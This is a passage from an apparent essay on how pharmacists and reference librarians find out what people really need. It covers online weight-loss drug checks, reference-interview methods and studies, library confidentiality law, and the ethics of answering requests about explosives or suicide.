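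The National Pharmacy Association, which represents independent pharmacies, welcomed the change. Its *Pharmacies back new GPhC online weight loss jab rules* (2025) refers to a "small number" of patients who had obtained higher-risk medicines without a proper consultation or a check of their history. Nobody seems to know the true number, because buyers who lie successfully have little reason to report it.

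### Evidence since the guidance

The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC inspection framework update adds guidance on supervision, websites and weight loss* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the GPhC told its inspectors to fail any pharmacy that supplies weight-loss medicines without independently verifying the patient's measurements. The regulator had replied to the ITV investigation that its guidance already required such checks, so the three sellers had either ignored the requirement or thought that photographs would satisfy it.

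The General Pharmaceutical Council's *Weight management medicines and services* (2026) reviewed inspection reports and complaints from January 2024 to December 2025 and concluded that pharmacies needed to assess risk and oversee these services better. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies*, the problems it found included services prescribing to people who did not meet the national eligibility criteria, carrying out no meaningful assessment, and supplying the drugs without any contact between prescriber and patient.

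Online pharmacies accounted for 49% of the concerns about weight-loss services, according to Chemist+Druggist's *Weight loss jabs*. To judge whether they are riskier than other pharmacies, we would need to know their share of patients. Many pharmacies were providing the service properly. The review period includes a year before the guidance, so we can't use these findings to measure how much the new rules helped.

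Even a perfect check of the buyer may not protect the person who takes the drug. *Around one in five adults would share weight-loss jabs with friends* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 19.7% of respondents to a survey commissioned by the online pharmacy Pharmacy2U said they would share weight-loss injections with friends or family. They might not actually do so, but a pharmacy could weigh a buyer accurately and the drug could still reach someone it never checked.

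People who fail a registered pharmacy's checks can also turn to a fake one. Bone (2026), in *Search engines could prioritise GB-registered pharmacies to tackle online fakes*, reports that the GPhC considers fake online pharmacies a "growing and significant threat to patient safety". It isn't clear how many of their customers a registered pharmacy had first turned away. A fake pharmacy may not ask about weight, and its injections may not contain the right drug.

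### Wanting a true answer or a particular one

The American and British forms ask for much the same information, such as measurements, illnesses and other medicines. The main difference between the man worried about his heart and the woman who weighs 60 kilograms is that he wants to find out whether the drug is suitable for him, while she has already decided that she wants it and sees the form as an obstacle. She resembles the codeine buyers who had learned which answers would get them another pack.

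Many people who want weight-loss injections are in the man's position. Someone with a BMI of 35 and high blood pressure has good reason to answer accurately, and a form may work well for her. But people with cosmetic motives fill in the same form, and a prescriber who sees only the answers can't tell the two groups apart. *Survey warns of 'lifestyle drive' for weight-loss medication* (Bone, 2026) describes a survey, commissioned by an online seller, which suggests that short-term appearance goals may be drawing people to the drugs.

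A buyer's honesty may also vary from one question to the next. The woman who lies about her weight might truthfully report an allergy, because an allergic reaction would defeat her purpose. She may mention a medicine that interacts with the injection if she expects advice about the dose, but leave it out if she expects a refusal. Buyers are therefore more likely to answer honestly when the answer changes the advice than when it decides whether they get the drug.

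In the British case, the pharmacy needed a fact that did not depend on the woman's word, such as a reading from a scale or an entry in her medical record. Rewording the question about weight would not have helped, because she understood it. For most rosuvastatin buyers, clear questions and correct arithmetic may be enough, along with a check of their medication history to catch what they forget. An AI model giving health advice usually has the web form's weakness of relying on what the user reports.

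## How librarians find out what a patron wants

A library patron seldom has a reason to lie at the reference desk, because the librarian uses her answers to choose a book, not to decide whether she can have it. Her first question can still mislead the librarian, because she may be guessing at what the library has or may not have worked out what she needs. The librarian uses the reference interview to get from that question to the need behind it.

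### Taylor's four levels of need

Most accounts of the method start with the American librarian Robert Taylor. For his 1968 article, Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, recorded long interviews with librarians and information specialists, many of whom served engineers and researchers. He described four levels of need:

1. The *visceral need* is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably can't put into words.
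2. The *conscious need* is a description in the person's head, still rambling and ambiguous.
3. The *formalized need* is a clear statement of the question in the person's own terms.
4. The *compromised need* is the question the person actually puts to the library, recast to fit what they think it can deliver.

The librarian hears the fourth and tries to work back to the third, or even the second, before searching.

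An exercise by Anne Lipow, who trained librarians to answer questions online, shows how much a patron's first question can differ from what he needs. *Virtual Reference Interviewing and Neutral Questioning* (Cowgill, Feldmann and Bowles, 2008) reproduces a version in which someone asks a librarian by chat for a copy of Van Gogh's *Girl with Ruffled Hair*. The librarian asks what he hopes to find instead of just sending a picture, and learns that he is a painter who already has a copy. He wants to paint the picture at its original size for his daughter, who looks like the girl. His copy gives the dimensions in centimeters, so he only needs them converted to inches, which comes to about 14 by 9.6.

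In Taylor's terms, the painter's formalized need was for two measurements. He turned it into a request for a picture because he hoped another copy would give the measurements in inches. His first message was clear and truthful, so the librarian could not tell from it that a picture would be no use to him.

Taylor's interviewees told similar stories. One patron wanted to check whether a certain place existed, and the inquiry became a search for information on rat repellents. Another asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to be working on a company proposal about commercial aviation. One librarian advised colleagues to be "eternally suspicious" of what people first ask for.

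According to Taylor, librarians try to learn five things: the subject, the patron's motive, the patron's background, how the question fits the way the library organizes its material, and what kind of answer the patron will accept. He considered the motive "probably the most critical", because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it.

Taylor's patrons used card catalogs and printed indexes. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, a commentary that borrows its title from Taylor's article, Tyckoson (2015) argues that people still struggle to put their needs into words when they search online. Nordlie compared logs of online searches with conversations between patrons and librarians. In both, people's opening queries were too general for what they wanted, but the searches with a librarian succeeded far more often. Some of that success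 may come from the librarian's knowledge of the sources, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the questions helped.

### Closed, open and neutral questions

A *closed question* restricts the patron to the answers the librarian offers. *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007) gives an example from a chat service: "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" An *open question* lets the patron reply in their own words.

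Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral questioning*, recommended a particular kind of open question. Brenda Dervin, a communication researcher, had developed a theory called *sense-making*, in which people seek information when a gap in their understanding stands between them and something they want to do. A librarian who uses *neutral questioning* therefore asks about three things:

- **Situation.** What has led the person to ask? ("What are you working on?")
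- **Gap.** What is the person missing? ("Where did you get stuck?")
- **Use.** What does the person hope to do with the answer? ("How would you like to use this?")

Suppose a man at a public library desk asks where the books on employment law are. The three styles of question could lead to quite different conversations.

A librarian who relies on closed questions might ask a patron, "Do you want a textbook or something for the general reader?" and then, "Would you like to take it home?" He answers both truthfully in under a minute, choosing a book for the general reader that he can take home, so she gives him a 300-page guide to workers' rights.

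If the librarian used open questions, she might begin, "What would you like to know about employment law?" The patron says he is interested in unpaid wages. "What about them?" she asks. He supposes he wants to know how people recover them. She finds the same guide and shows him the chapter on wage claims.

If the librarian uses neutral questions, she might say, "We have employment law in several places, and some of the best material is online. What are you trying to do?" The patron explains that a café owes him his last month's pay and he is filling in a claim form. She asks where he got stuck. He has to enter his total earnings and doesn't know whether to count tips. When she asks how he would like to use what they find, he says he hopes to finish the form tonight because it is due on Friday. She prints the official notes for the form and gives him the number of a free advice service in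 case the notes don't answer his question.

With the closed questions, the librarian assumed that the man wanted a book. With the open ones, the librarian learned his subject, but he would still have gone home without knowing what to write on the form. The neutral questions led to the most useful answer, but they also led him to reveal the most about his private affairs, at a desk where other people could be listening. The librarian could still have found the notes if he had said only that he was stuck on a form about unpaid wages.

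Invented conversations like this one make neutral questioning look good. In a similar textbook example that Cowgill and colleagues quote, a patron asks for travel information, and only the neutral question reveals that she wants to know which plays will be on in New York next month. According to the textbook, librarians do not usually question people this way, though they can learn to. In *Neutral Questioning*, Lin (2010) called for more empirical research on the technique.

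Supporters of neutral questions disagree about who controls the conversation. Lipow thought the questions left control with the patron. Lin argues that patrons can express themselves freely but the librarian stays in control by steering them toward the situation, the gap and the use. Both descriptions fit the man at the desk, who chose his own words but probably would not have mentioned Friday if the librarian had not asked.

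Dervin and Dewdney wanted librarians to keep using the other styles of question too. A closed question is quicker once the librarian understands the need and only has to find out whether the patron prefers a book or an article. Some requests need no questions at all. In one of Radford and Connaway's examples, a user can't find a particular court form online, and the librarian just sends the link.

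Lipow also suggested that, in a chat, the librarian give a quick, tentative answer and ask a neutral question in the same message. Patrons can then explain further if they need something else, and those who meant exactly what they asked aren't held up.

### The argument about "why"

Taylor thought librarians should find out why a person wants the information, yet librarians are often told never to ask "Why do you want this information?" Both can be good advice if the problem is how the patron interprets the question.

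*Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* (Dewdney and Michell, 1997) uses linguistics and philosophy to explain the difficulty with "why" questions. A librarian may ask "why" to work out which shelf to go to, but the patron may hear a demand to justify the request. Speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying something, helps explain this, because the same words can serve as an inquiry or a challenge. According to *Real Questions, Real Needs* (2005), a reader's summary of the article, a patron may find the question intrusive and reply "None of your business".

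Suppose a woman asks for books on divorce and the librarian says, "Why do you want those?" She may be writing an essay, or her husband may have left her that morning. Either way, the librarian hasn't explained the reason for asking, so she might reasonably suspect curiosity or disapproval.

Dewdney and Michell suggest two remedies. The first is *contextualization*, which means giving the patron enough context to understand why the librarian is asking. For example, a librarian might say, "The books on divorce law are upstairs and the ones on helping children through it are down here, so which would be more useful?" Radford and Connaway quote a similar ready-made chat message, in which the librarian asks whether the question is for a school assignment and, if so, for which grade, so as not to send something too hard or too easy. Hussainy gave Australian pharmacists much the same advice about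 emergency contraception.

The second remedy is a neutral question. But neutral questions ask about intended use, which sounds much like asking for a person's purpose. "What are you hoping to do with this?" and "Why do you want this?" can produce the same answer.

As with the book on poisons, the difference is partly in what the patron has to explain. If the librarian asks what the woman hopes to do with the books, the woman can say she wants to know how long a divorce takes, without saying whose divorce it is.

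How the librarian uses the answer matters even more. In a reference interview, the answer only helps the librarian choose among sources. If the woman says she would rather not explain, she should still get the books, though perhaps not the best ones for her. A question about use is then a need question. If the librarian withheld the books until the woman gave a good enough reason, the same question would be a purpose question, and she would have an incentive to invent an answer, as some buyers of codeine and weight-loss injections did.

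The wording of a question can make this distinction unclear. One of Lipow's sample questions for online librarians is "Can you give me a little background on your interest in this?" A patron with a sensitive topic might hear that as another way of asking "why", especially if the librarian doesn't explain the reason for the question.

Taylor's evidence came from librarians who often knew the people they served. One of them asked new patrons which group they worked in and who their leader was. An engineer may be happy to tell a company librarian about a project they are both paid to support, but a stranger in a public library has less reason to be so open, so Taylor's case for finding out the motive is stronger for company libraries than for public ones. Dewdney and Michell's article is mainly theoretical and doesn't show how often patrons in either place take offense.

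### Questions asked for somebody else

A patron can't always explain what a question is for, because it may be someone else's. The library researcher Melissa Gross called this an *imposed query*. In the definition Radford and Connaway quote, the person who constructs the question "asks someone else to transact it". A *self-generated query*, such as a request for advice on a climbing trip, comes from the patron's own life.

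Some patrons ask questions that someone else gave them, and school assignments are a common example. One student in Radford and Connaway's chat examples needed websites and at least one book about types of pyramid for a history poster. Adults also ask questions for other people. Another user worked for a political science professor who wanted information from a press directory that the campus didn't have.

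Suppose a boy asks for "a primary source about the Great Fire of London". The librarian asks what he hopes to find out, and he says he doesn't know and that his teacher just told him to bring one. He may not know that a primary source is something like a diary from the time. The librarian also needs to know what the teacher wants the class to learn, which the boy can't describe. It would be better to ask what his teacher said, or whether he has the assignment sheet.

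Taylor noticed the problem before it had this name. One of his interviewees described how a company's vice president might send a capable researcher to the library as a messenger. The researcher often didn't know the reason for the request, and the librarian had to bring the vice president into the conversation without making the researcher look incompetent.

Librarians can ask who a question is for, much as pharmacists ask who the medicine is for, the first question in WWHAM. A librarian who learns that a patron is asking for someone else can ask about that person's reading level or deadline, or offer several sources for the patron to take back. A search based on the patron's own interests could easily turn up the wrong material.

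### What the 2023 guidelines tell staff to do

The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA) has published guidelines on how reference staff should behave since 1996. The committee behind the first version wanted to identify visible staff behavior associated with patrons' good opinions of the service, according to the history in RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), a draft of the latest revision. The final version came out in 2023, and *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024), a Chinese-language page, reproduces its English wording item by item.

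The guidelines have six parts: inclusion, approachability, engagement, searching, evaluation and closure. The part on engagement covers most of the interview. It explains that people may ask only what they think a library worker can answer, or what they are comfortable telling a stranger, which is close to Taylor's idea of a compromised need. Staff should then:

- listen while the person fully states the need and their interest in the topic
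- use both open and closed questions to identify the need
- restate the question and ask the person to confirm it
- avoid "expressing judgment, especially for controversial or sensitive topics"

During the search, librarians should ask what the person has already tried, much as a pharmacist using WWHAM asks about action already taken. They should keep using open questions and check how well the results meet the person's need. Before the conversation ends, they should confirm that the person has what they came for and, if necessary, refer them to someone else.

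One of the numbered instructions tells staff to clarify the "informational objectives" of the inquiry, which could include asking how the person will use the information. But none tells staff to ask why the person wants it, and none mentions neutral questioning by name. Another instruction says to engage with people "on their own terms and without assumptions". A librarian who assumes that a teenager's question about pregnancy is for homework would be ignoring that instruction.

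The association repeated the main points in RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, which its board approved in September 2025. Librarians should use open and closed questions to work out what the person needs, and remain non-judgmental as they help the person rephrase it. They should also find out what the person already knows, how recent the information has to be, and which language and format would suit them.

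### The "55 percent rule"

In the 1980s, researchers often judged reference desks by the accuracy of their answers. Peter Hernon and Charles McClure ran the best-known test. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*, a review of their study, explains that library science students posed as ordinary users and asked staff 390 questions from a set list over four months. Staff answered 241 (62%) correctly. Government documents librarians were right 65% of the time and reference librarians 59%.

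Hernon and McClure combined these results with those of earlier studies to produce the "55 percent rule", according to which reference staff answer only a little over half of such questions correctly. The figure alarmed librarians and provoked years of argument.

Critics of the tests objected that real patrons often bring questions without a single right answer. A librarian may also help by teaching someone to search or referring them to an expert, which leaves a researcher no fact to mark as correct. In *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*, Jardine instead surveyed users at the University at Albany about how satisfied they were with librarians' behavior, including attitude and interest. Defenders replied that researchers had designed the tests only for factual and bibliographic questions, and that studies using other methods had supported the results.

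The defenders' reply also shows why the rule provides little evidence about the reference interview. A tester who asks a factual question from a list has already stated the need clearly. In Gross's terms, the testers were asking imposed queries, so they had no situation of their own for the librarian to discover. A wrong answer could just as easily come from a poor search as from a poor interview.

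### How often the interview happens

Catherine Ross, Patricia Dewdney and their colleagues at the University of Western Ontario avoided this problem in their long-running Library Visit Study. They sent library science students to reference desks with questions that mattered to the students personally. Each student then wrote an account of the visit and said whether they would be willing to return.

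The later phases of the project included email and chat. *Virtual versus Face-to-Face Reference* (2005) compares 261 accounts of in-person visits with 85 of online exchanges and finds that the online users were less satisfied, judging by their willingness to return. In *The Library Visit Study*, Nilsen finds inadequate interviewing both in person and online. *Evaluating Virtual Reference from the Users' Perspective*, an article on the third phase, concludes that the interview "has almost disappeared" from online reference.

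Logan, Barrett and Pagotto, in *Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users* (2019), give the figures from that phase:

| What the student reported | Share of online exchanges |
|---|---|
| No reference interview | 80% |
| No follow-up question at the end | 70% |
| A referral to a source, with no check that it held the answer | 38% |

The students associated all three with dissatisfaction. Skipping the interview could mean that the librarian asked no questions to clarify the need.

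Other services did better. At Carnegie Mellon University, closed clarifying questions appeared in 46% of chats and open ones in 17%. The Canadian students may have been stricter because they were learning to conduct reference interviews and would notice when a librarian skipped one. In some of the exchanges without questions, the request may also have been clear already.

Lipow warned that librarians are tempted to skip the interview and start searching as soon as they read a typed question, because it looks more carefully thought out than a spoken one. Decades earlier, one of Taylor's interviewees had complained that writing a question down "doesn't help one bit", because the librarian gets no feedback from the person who wrote it.

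### Whether patrons like the questions

The evidence on users' reactions is less favorable to the interview than the textbooks might suggest. Kwon and Gregory, in *The Effects of Librarians’ Behavioral Performance on User Satisfaction in Chat Reference*, matched 422 chat transcripts from a public library system with surveys of the same users. They looked for ten types of behavior that an earlier version of the RUSA guidelines recommended. Users were more satisfied when librarians showed six of the ten, and five of these strongly predicted satisfaction:

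- listening in a receptive and cordial way
- searching for the patron or together with them
- providing sources
- asking whether the answer was complete
- inviting the patron to come back

Only one of these five is a question about what the patron needs, and the librarian asks it at the end. "Does this completely answer your question?" gives the patron a chance to correct a misunderstanding, even if the librarian skipped the interview. The painter could have replied that he already had a picture and wanted measurements in inches.

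Logan and colleagues studied 473 chats from a service that Ontario's universities share, including all 217 in which users gave a neutral or dissatisfied response in the exit survey. After adjusting for ten other features of the chat, they found that the odds of such a response were about twice as high when the librarian had asked at least one clarifying question. They found no significant association between these responses and restating the question to confirm it.

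Librarians are more likely to ask clarifying questions when a request is confusing or difficult, and difficult requests are more likely to end badly. The statistical model did not adjust for difficulty, so its result does not show that clarifying questions annoy people. In their survey comments, dissatisfied users complained that the librarian had not understood what they needed. The researchers still consider clarifying questions necessary. They suspect that people want librarians to understand them but find it tiresome to type complicated explanations.

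A patron's satisfaction is also a weak test of whether the librarian found the real need. Librarians at Texas A&M University rephrased the user's question in only 10% of chats, but 82% of the transcripts contained signs that the user was satisfied. The man with the unpaid wages might have rated the librarian who asked closed questions highly as he left with his 300-page guide, before finding out that evening that it did not tell him whether to count his tips.

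## What librarians do not ask or keep, and the dangerous request

The man with the unpaid wages told a librarian where he was stuck, when his claim was due and who owed him money. Neutral questioning tends to bring out details like these, so a librarian who is good at it learns a lot about strangers. The profession's rules leave librarians fairly free to ask such questions but limit what they can do with the answers.

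### What happens to the answers

The main statement of these rules in the United States is the American Library Association's *Privacy*, last amended in June 2025. It is a professional policy, not a law, and it interprets the association's Library Bill of Rights. The policy makes reference questions and interviews confidential, along with loan records and whatever a person does on the library's digital services. Everyone who works in the library, including volunteers, has to respect that confidentiality.

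The American Library Association's *Privacy and Confidentiality Q&A*, an older guide for staff whose current version dates from 2019, distinguishes privacy from confidentiality. A person has privacy if she can look into a subject without anyone examining her interest in it. Once the library holds information that identifies her, confidentiality requires the library to keep it from others. The woman who wanted a book on poisons has privacy if the librarian doesn't make her explain herself, and confidentiality if the library doesn't tell others what she asked for or borrowed, even if they saw her at the desk.

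Under the 2025 policy, libraries should also practice *data minimization*, collecting and keeping only the personal information that a stated task requires. They should tell people what the information is for, keep it for as short a time as possible and make it anonymous where they can. They should collect nonessential information only after the person agrees. The association took these principles from the European Union's data protection law, which generally doesn't apply to American libraries.

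For most reference questions, the librarian doesn't need a name. If she has to email the answer, she needs an address until she has sent it. If the woman borrows the book on poisons, the library needs a record of who has it. Once she has returned the book and paid any fine, the library has little reason to keep that record. The pharmacy in Perth has to keep its pseudoephedrine records for longer so that someone can consult them later.

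The 2019 guide advises libraries not to collect data "just in case". A library that wants to know how many people ask about housing can count the questions without writing down who asked them. The guide also warns against collecting information that could do great harm in the wrong hands, such as a person's immigration status.

Deleting everything immediately would also have a drawback, because nobody could then check how well the librarians had done. The study of chat reference in Ontario relied on stored transcripts. According to the guide, libraries that record online conversations should tell users, remove identifying details and regularly purge the records.

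Staff should also avoid inferring things about people from their use of the library. A patron who asks for three books on divorce may be a law student, a novelist or a man worried about a sibling's divorce. The librarian has to guess some things, such as whether he wants a scholarly book or a simple one. He can correct that guess on the spot, but he won't know if she has silently concluded something about his marriage.

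### Spies, explosives and library cards

In 1970, federal agents began asking American libraries who had borrowed books about explosives. Libraries responded differently, according to Rhoda Garoogian's article on confidentiality in Robert Hauptman's collection *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* (1991). In Milwaukee, the city attorney ruled that the loan slips were public records, and the librarian complied. The Atlanta library refused to show its records without a subpoena.

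The American Library Association adopted a policy on the confidentiality of library records that same year. Its code of ethics had included a duty of confidentiality since 1939, but Sills's *Library Privacy Heroes* describes libraries' earlier commitment to privacy as less certain.

In 1987, FBI agents asked a clerk at Columbia University's math and science library about foreigners who were using it. The visit led to the disclosure of the Library Awareness Program, in which agents had gone to libraries across the country to find out what particular patrons were reading. The FBI defended the program by saying that foreign spies were using libraries to get sensitive information.

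Some ordinary readers were afraid of surveillance. In 1988 a woman called a library in Brooklyn to ask about newspaper reports on a Soviet Communist Party congress. The librarian told her how to look them up, and she asked whether the librarian would "report me to the FBI". The librarian promised not to, but the woman was still afraid to send anyone to the library. Garoogian uses her story to show that surveillance discourages people from reading. We can't know from a story like this how many people stayed away, and a library would have trouble counting them.

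The best-known legal challenge came from Connecticut. In 2005 the FBI sent a *national security letter*, a demand for records that needs no judge's approval, to a nonprofit that ran the computer system for more than two dozen of the state's libraries. The FBI wanted to know who had used a library computer during part of one afternoon. It also forbade the recipients to tell anyone about the letter.

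Four librarians who ran the organization refused to comply and sued. A federal judge ruled that the ban on speaking violated the First Amendment, but the ban stayed in place while the government appealed. Congress was then debating whether to renew the law that had widened the use of such letters, and the four could not say publicly that they had received one. In 2006 the government stopped defending the ban and then withdrew its demand for the records.

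### What the law protects

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had laws protecting library records by about 1989. The American Library Association now counts 48 states with such laws, and attorneys general in the other two have issued opinions recognizing the privacy of these records.

These laws mostly stop librarians from handing over records voluntarily. Almost all the early ones allowed disclosure under a court order or subpoena, and many allowed it with the patron's consent. Some covered only loans or only public libraries. Garoogian wanted patrons to have a legal privilege like the one lawyers' clients have, which would keep their reading out of court, but no court had recognized such a privilege.

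A library can't promise a patron that nobody will ever see her record, but it can avoid keeping one. After an attempt to kill a US president, the only identification on the suspect was a library card, and reporters from *Newsweek* demanded to see the library's loan records. A county attorney told the library to let them, and they spent three days looking through everybody's loans. If the library had erased each loan when the book came back, they would have seen only current loans.

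Another librarian told Garoogian about a returned book that fell open at a detailed plan to assassinate the president, including the date. She reported it to the Secret Service on her own initiative but refused to name the borrower without a legal order. Agents pressed her and several city officials for five days before serving her with two subpoenas, and she then gave them the name. If the plot had been real and the date close, the five-day delay might have mattered a great deal.

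The 2025 policy gives children the same right to privacy as adults, and age is the first ground it lists on which libraries should not limit that right. The 2019 guide says that the law varies from state to state and that some public libraries treat minors slightly differently according to their age. It advises librarians not to tell parents what the parents could find out by asking the child.

Some newer laws push libraries to ask patrons for more information. Under a 2024 Idaho law, a child or parent can sue a public or school library that let a minor obtain material the state considers harmful to minors and didn't move it to an adults-only area within 60 days of a written request. A library with such an area has to keep children out, and the obvious way is to check ages. The public library in the small town of Donnelly didn't have space for a separate area, so it announced that it would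 admit only adults and children whose parents had signed a waiver.

An identity check like this conflicts with the association's view of minors' rights, but it doesn't have to produce a record, because a librarian can look at a driver's license and hand it back. That would protect an adult's privacy fairly well, but it wouldn't help a 15-year-old who wanted to read about sex without telling his parents.

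### When a library book becomes evidence

A sheriff's narcotics deputy believed that people interested in satanism tended to use drugs, so he brought a library a subpoena for a year's loan records on everyone who had borrowed books about it. The library's director took the subpoena to a senior official in the district attorney's office, who found that the deputy was not investigating any particular crime. The office withdrew the subpoena, but the newspapers had heard about it. Some frightened readers wanted to give up their library cards, and one mother used her own card to borrow a book on witchcraft so that it wouldn't appear on her son's.

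A 1988 murder trial in Seattle is a harder case. Prosecutors accused a woman of killing her husband by putting cyanide in his painkillers, and pointed out that she had borrowed library books that discussed cyanide. She said she had wanted to read about poisonous plants because she was worried about the children she looked after. Plenty of people borrow books on poisons for that reason. Garoogian cites the trial to show how little reading habits prove, but the example is awkward because the jury convicted the woman, partly on other evidence.

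Library records can help once the police have a crime and a suspect. The deputy was trying to do something much harder: start with a list of readers and work out which were criminals. Most people who read about witchcraft, poisons or bombs never commit a crime connected with the subject, so such a list would consist almost entirely of innocent people.

### A question about explosives

In 1976, Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, tested how reference librarians would treat a man who seemed dangerous. According to Rootes (2003), in *Information Ethics, A Philosophical Approach*, Hauptman visited six public and seven academic libraries and tried to come across as a person of questionable character. At each one, he made sure he was speaking to the reference librarian, then asked for information on making a small explosive and asked whether it could blow up a suburban house.

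*PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts* (Holt, 2003) reports that the librarians mostly helped Hauptman without asking much, though their help was not always useful. Hauptman was appalled. He concluded that librarians' responsibility for community safety outweighs their traditional commitment to a person's right to seek information. He accused the librarians who had helped him of following their profession's ethics unthinkingly instead of making their own moral judgment.

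The article started a long argument. Hauptman later wrote that the library literature had contained virtually nothing on ethics before it appeared.

Thirteen visits are too few to show how librarians in general behave. Even if one librarian in five would have turned Hauptman away, there would be about a 5% chance that 13 librarians picked at random would all be willing to help. Hauptman also made all the visits himself, so we can't tell how much the librarians' responses depended on the question and how much on him. Some may not have found him threatening, and we can't know from his account what they were thinking.

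Researchers also have to decide what counts as a good result. Those who sent simulated patients to pharmacies could usually compare the sale with a clinical guideline. Hauptman counted willing help as a failure, but a researcher who believed in unrestricted access could have made the same 13 visits, recorded the same conversations and praised the librarians for treating a shabby stranger like anyone else.

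The test does show that reference librarians at more than one library treated an alarming question as routine. That was enough for Hauptman to start a debate about whether librarians should respond this way.

### Cocaine, suicide and corpses

Robert Dowd repeated the test in 1989 with a question about freebasing, a way of smoking cocaine. He called his study "yet another unobtrusive test of reference performance", which placed it alongside the tests that had produced the 55 percent rule. His question raised a different moral problem from Hauptman's, because smoking cocaine mainly endangers the smoker, while blowing up a house endangers whoever is inside it.

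*Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?* (Juznic, Urbanija and colleagues, 2001) tested whether public librarians in Slovenia would be reluctant to help with disturbing subjects, namely suicide, necrophilia and pictures of corpses. It concluded that the issue was the quality of the reference service, not ethical difficulty.

Poor service and moral reluctance are easy to confuse. A librarian asked about suicide might search for two minutes and say that she can't find anything, either because she disapproves of the question or because she isn't very good at searching. Hernon and McClure's testers often left with wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, so a librarian who fails to give a patron what he wanted doesn't necessarily disapprove of his question.

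Researchers could separate the two explanations by also asking each library an equally difficult but harmless question. If staff did well on the history of bridges and badly on suicide, reluctance would be a more likely explanation. The researchers would also need many more visits and several testers, because results can depend on who is asking, as they did in the German calls about emergency contraception.

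The three Slovenian subjects also differ in what could go wrong. A person who asks about suicide may be in immediate danger. Someone who wants pictures of corpses may be an art or medical student, or a person with morbid tastes, and is unlikely to hurt anybody by looking at them. A librarian who treated all three requests alike would be reacting to how unpleasant they are, which is a poor guide to the danger.

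None of these tests can show whether answering leads to harm, because the people asking were researchers who were not going to build or take anything. Finding out would require knowing what real patrons did after they left, and libraries try not to keep that kind of record.

### Suspicion and knowledge

Hauptman thought the danger to other people should have stopped the librarians from helping him. The usual reply is that they could not have known what he intended. Holt points out that he could have been a bomber or a thriller writer. He turned out to be a library scholar doing research, so a librarian who refused him would have misjudged him.

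Bunge, in *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, tries to say when a refusal would be justified. He sees a conflict between a librarian's special duty to the person at the desk and everyone's duty not to help injure others. He thinks Hauptman was wrong to treat the problem as a conflict between professional and personal ethics. If librarians could follow their personal ethics, one who objected to birth control could refuse to help a patron find out about it.

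A librarian weighing the two should consider how certain she is that harm will follow and how serious it would be. Bunge says a vague suspicion is not enough, but a librarian with "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" of an injurious purpose could ethically refuse. She should still treat the person courteously, and she should consider how a refusal would affect other patrons. If librarians told teachers about suspected plagiarism, for example, students might stop asking them for help with anything.

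By this standard, Hauptman's librarians had reason to worry but not enough to refuse. The harm would have been very serious, and the mention of a house was disturbing. But Hauptman didn't say he meant to destroy one, and a crime novelist might have asked the same question.

The librarians could have asked the patron why he wanted to know, but it is hard to see what they would have gained. A bomber could claim to be writing a novel. Unlike a seller of explosives precursors in the European Union, a reference librarian has nothing to check the answer against. Asking would embarrass honest patrons and stop only criminals who had not prepared a false answer.

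Some patrons reveal what they intend without being asked, as when a man says he wants to blow up his neighbor's house. Bunge would let the librarian refuse such a request. The American Library Association's 2019 guide tells staff to report to the police any illegal behavior they observe, but it objects to librarians monitoring what people read in case some of them turn out to be criminals. Even Holt, who is critical of surveillance, accepts that anyone with concrete knowledge of a plot has to decide what to do about it.

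Hauptman and his critics therefore disagree mostly about what librarians should do when they suspect someone is dangerous but don't clearly know. As an invented example, suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask a librarian about explosives is planning to hurt someone. Suppose also that librarians would recognize nine out of ten such people, but would wrongly suspect one in 20 of the rest. Out of 10,000 people asking, they would suspect about 500 innocent people and probably the dangerous one. Real librarians might do better or worse, but when dangerous people are this rare, even a good judge of character will mostly suspect innocent people.

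A librarian's refusal may not prevent a bombing, because a determined person could have tried another library in 1976 and can search online now. This weakens the argument a defender of Hauptman could make, that refusing 500 people a book is a small harm if it prevents one bombing. The harm also depends on what the librarian does with her suspicion. A novelist loses an afternoon if she only refuses the book, but may have much more to worry about if she also gives the novelist's name to the police.

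Holt describes a woman in Raleigh, North Carolina, who used a shared computer at her apartment complex to read "Bomb School", a newspaper investigation of demolition training at a military base. Someone noticed, and days later the police visited her because they thought she might be a bomber. A librarian who reports a patron because of a title alone could easily cause a similar visit, so reporting a patron ought to require better evidence than refusing a request.

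Bunge's stronger argument is about trusting people with information. He quotes another librarian, John Swan, who wrote that "reading about bomb building is not the same as bombing". He also quotes Dorothy Broderick, who worried more about decisions people make in ignorance than about those they make with information. Both are surely right about most readers. Their arguments are less reassuring about the rare reader who means harm, because one person with a bomb can kill many people.

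### Handing over a warning as well

Some librarians favor a middle course, supplying the material along with information about its dangers. A patron who asks about a drug would also get material on overdoses and how to get help, and one who asks about explosives would also get accounts of people injured while making them. These librarians reason that someone they don't help may search alone and find instructions without any warnings.

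A warning works best when the person asking is the one in danger. Someone curious about cocaine may not know how easily it can kill him, and he has every reason to want to know. A warning is much less likely to stop a person who wants to hurt others, since he would not be the one to suffer. It would have been a sensible answer to Dowd's question but only a partial answer to Hauptman's, though it might have put off a teenager who wanted to make a loud bang.

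A warning can also sound like the kind of judgment that RUSA tells staff to avoid. A patron who asks for a history of the opium trade doesn't need a lecture on addiction. A librarian can avoid sounding judgmental by offering a source on health effects in the same way as the history: "This one covers the history, and this one has a good chapter on the health effects." The patron can ignore the second source if he likes. Bunge stresses that librarians are not competent to give medical advice, so a librarian should rely on published sources or suggest a doctor or a poison center.

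In 1983 the magazine *American Libraries* asked its readers whether it was ethical to help a student find a suicide manual, "and is that all you do?" Bunge mentions such requests as cases that tempt librarians to be paternalistic, and he argues that patrons should be free to direct their own lives. That argument is weakest for a person in a crisis, who may want something very different a week later.

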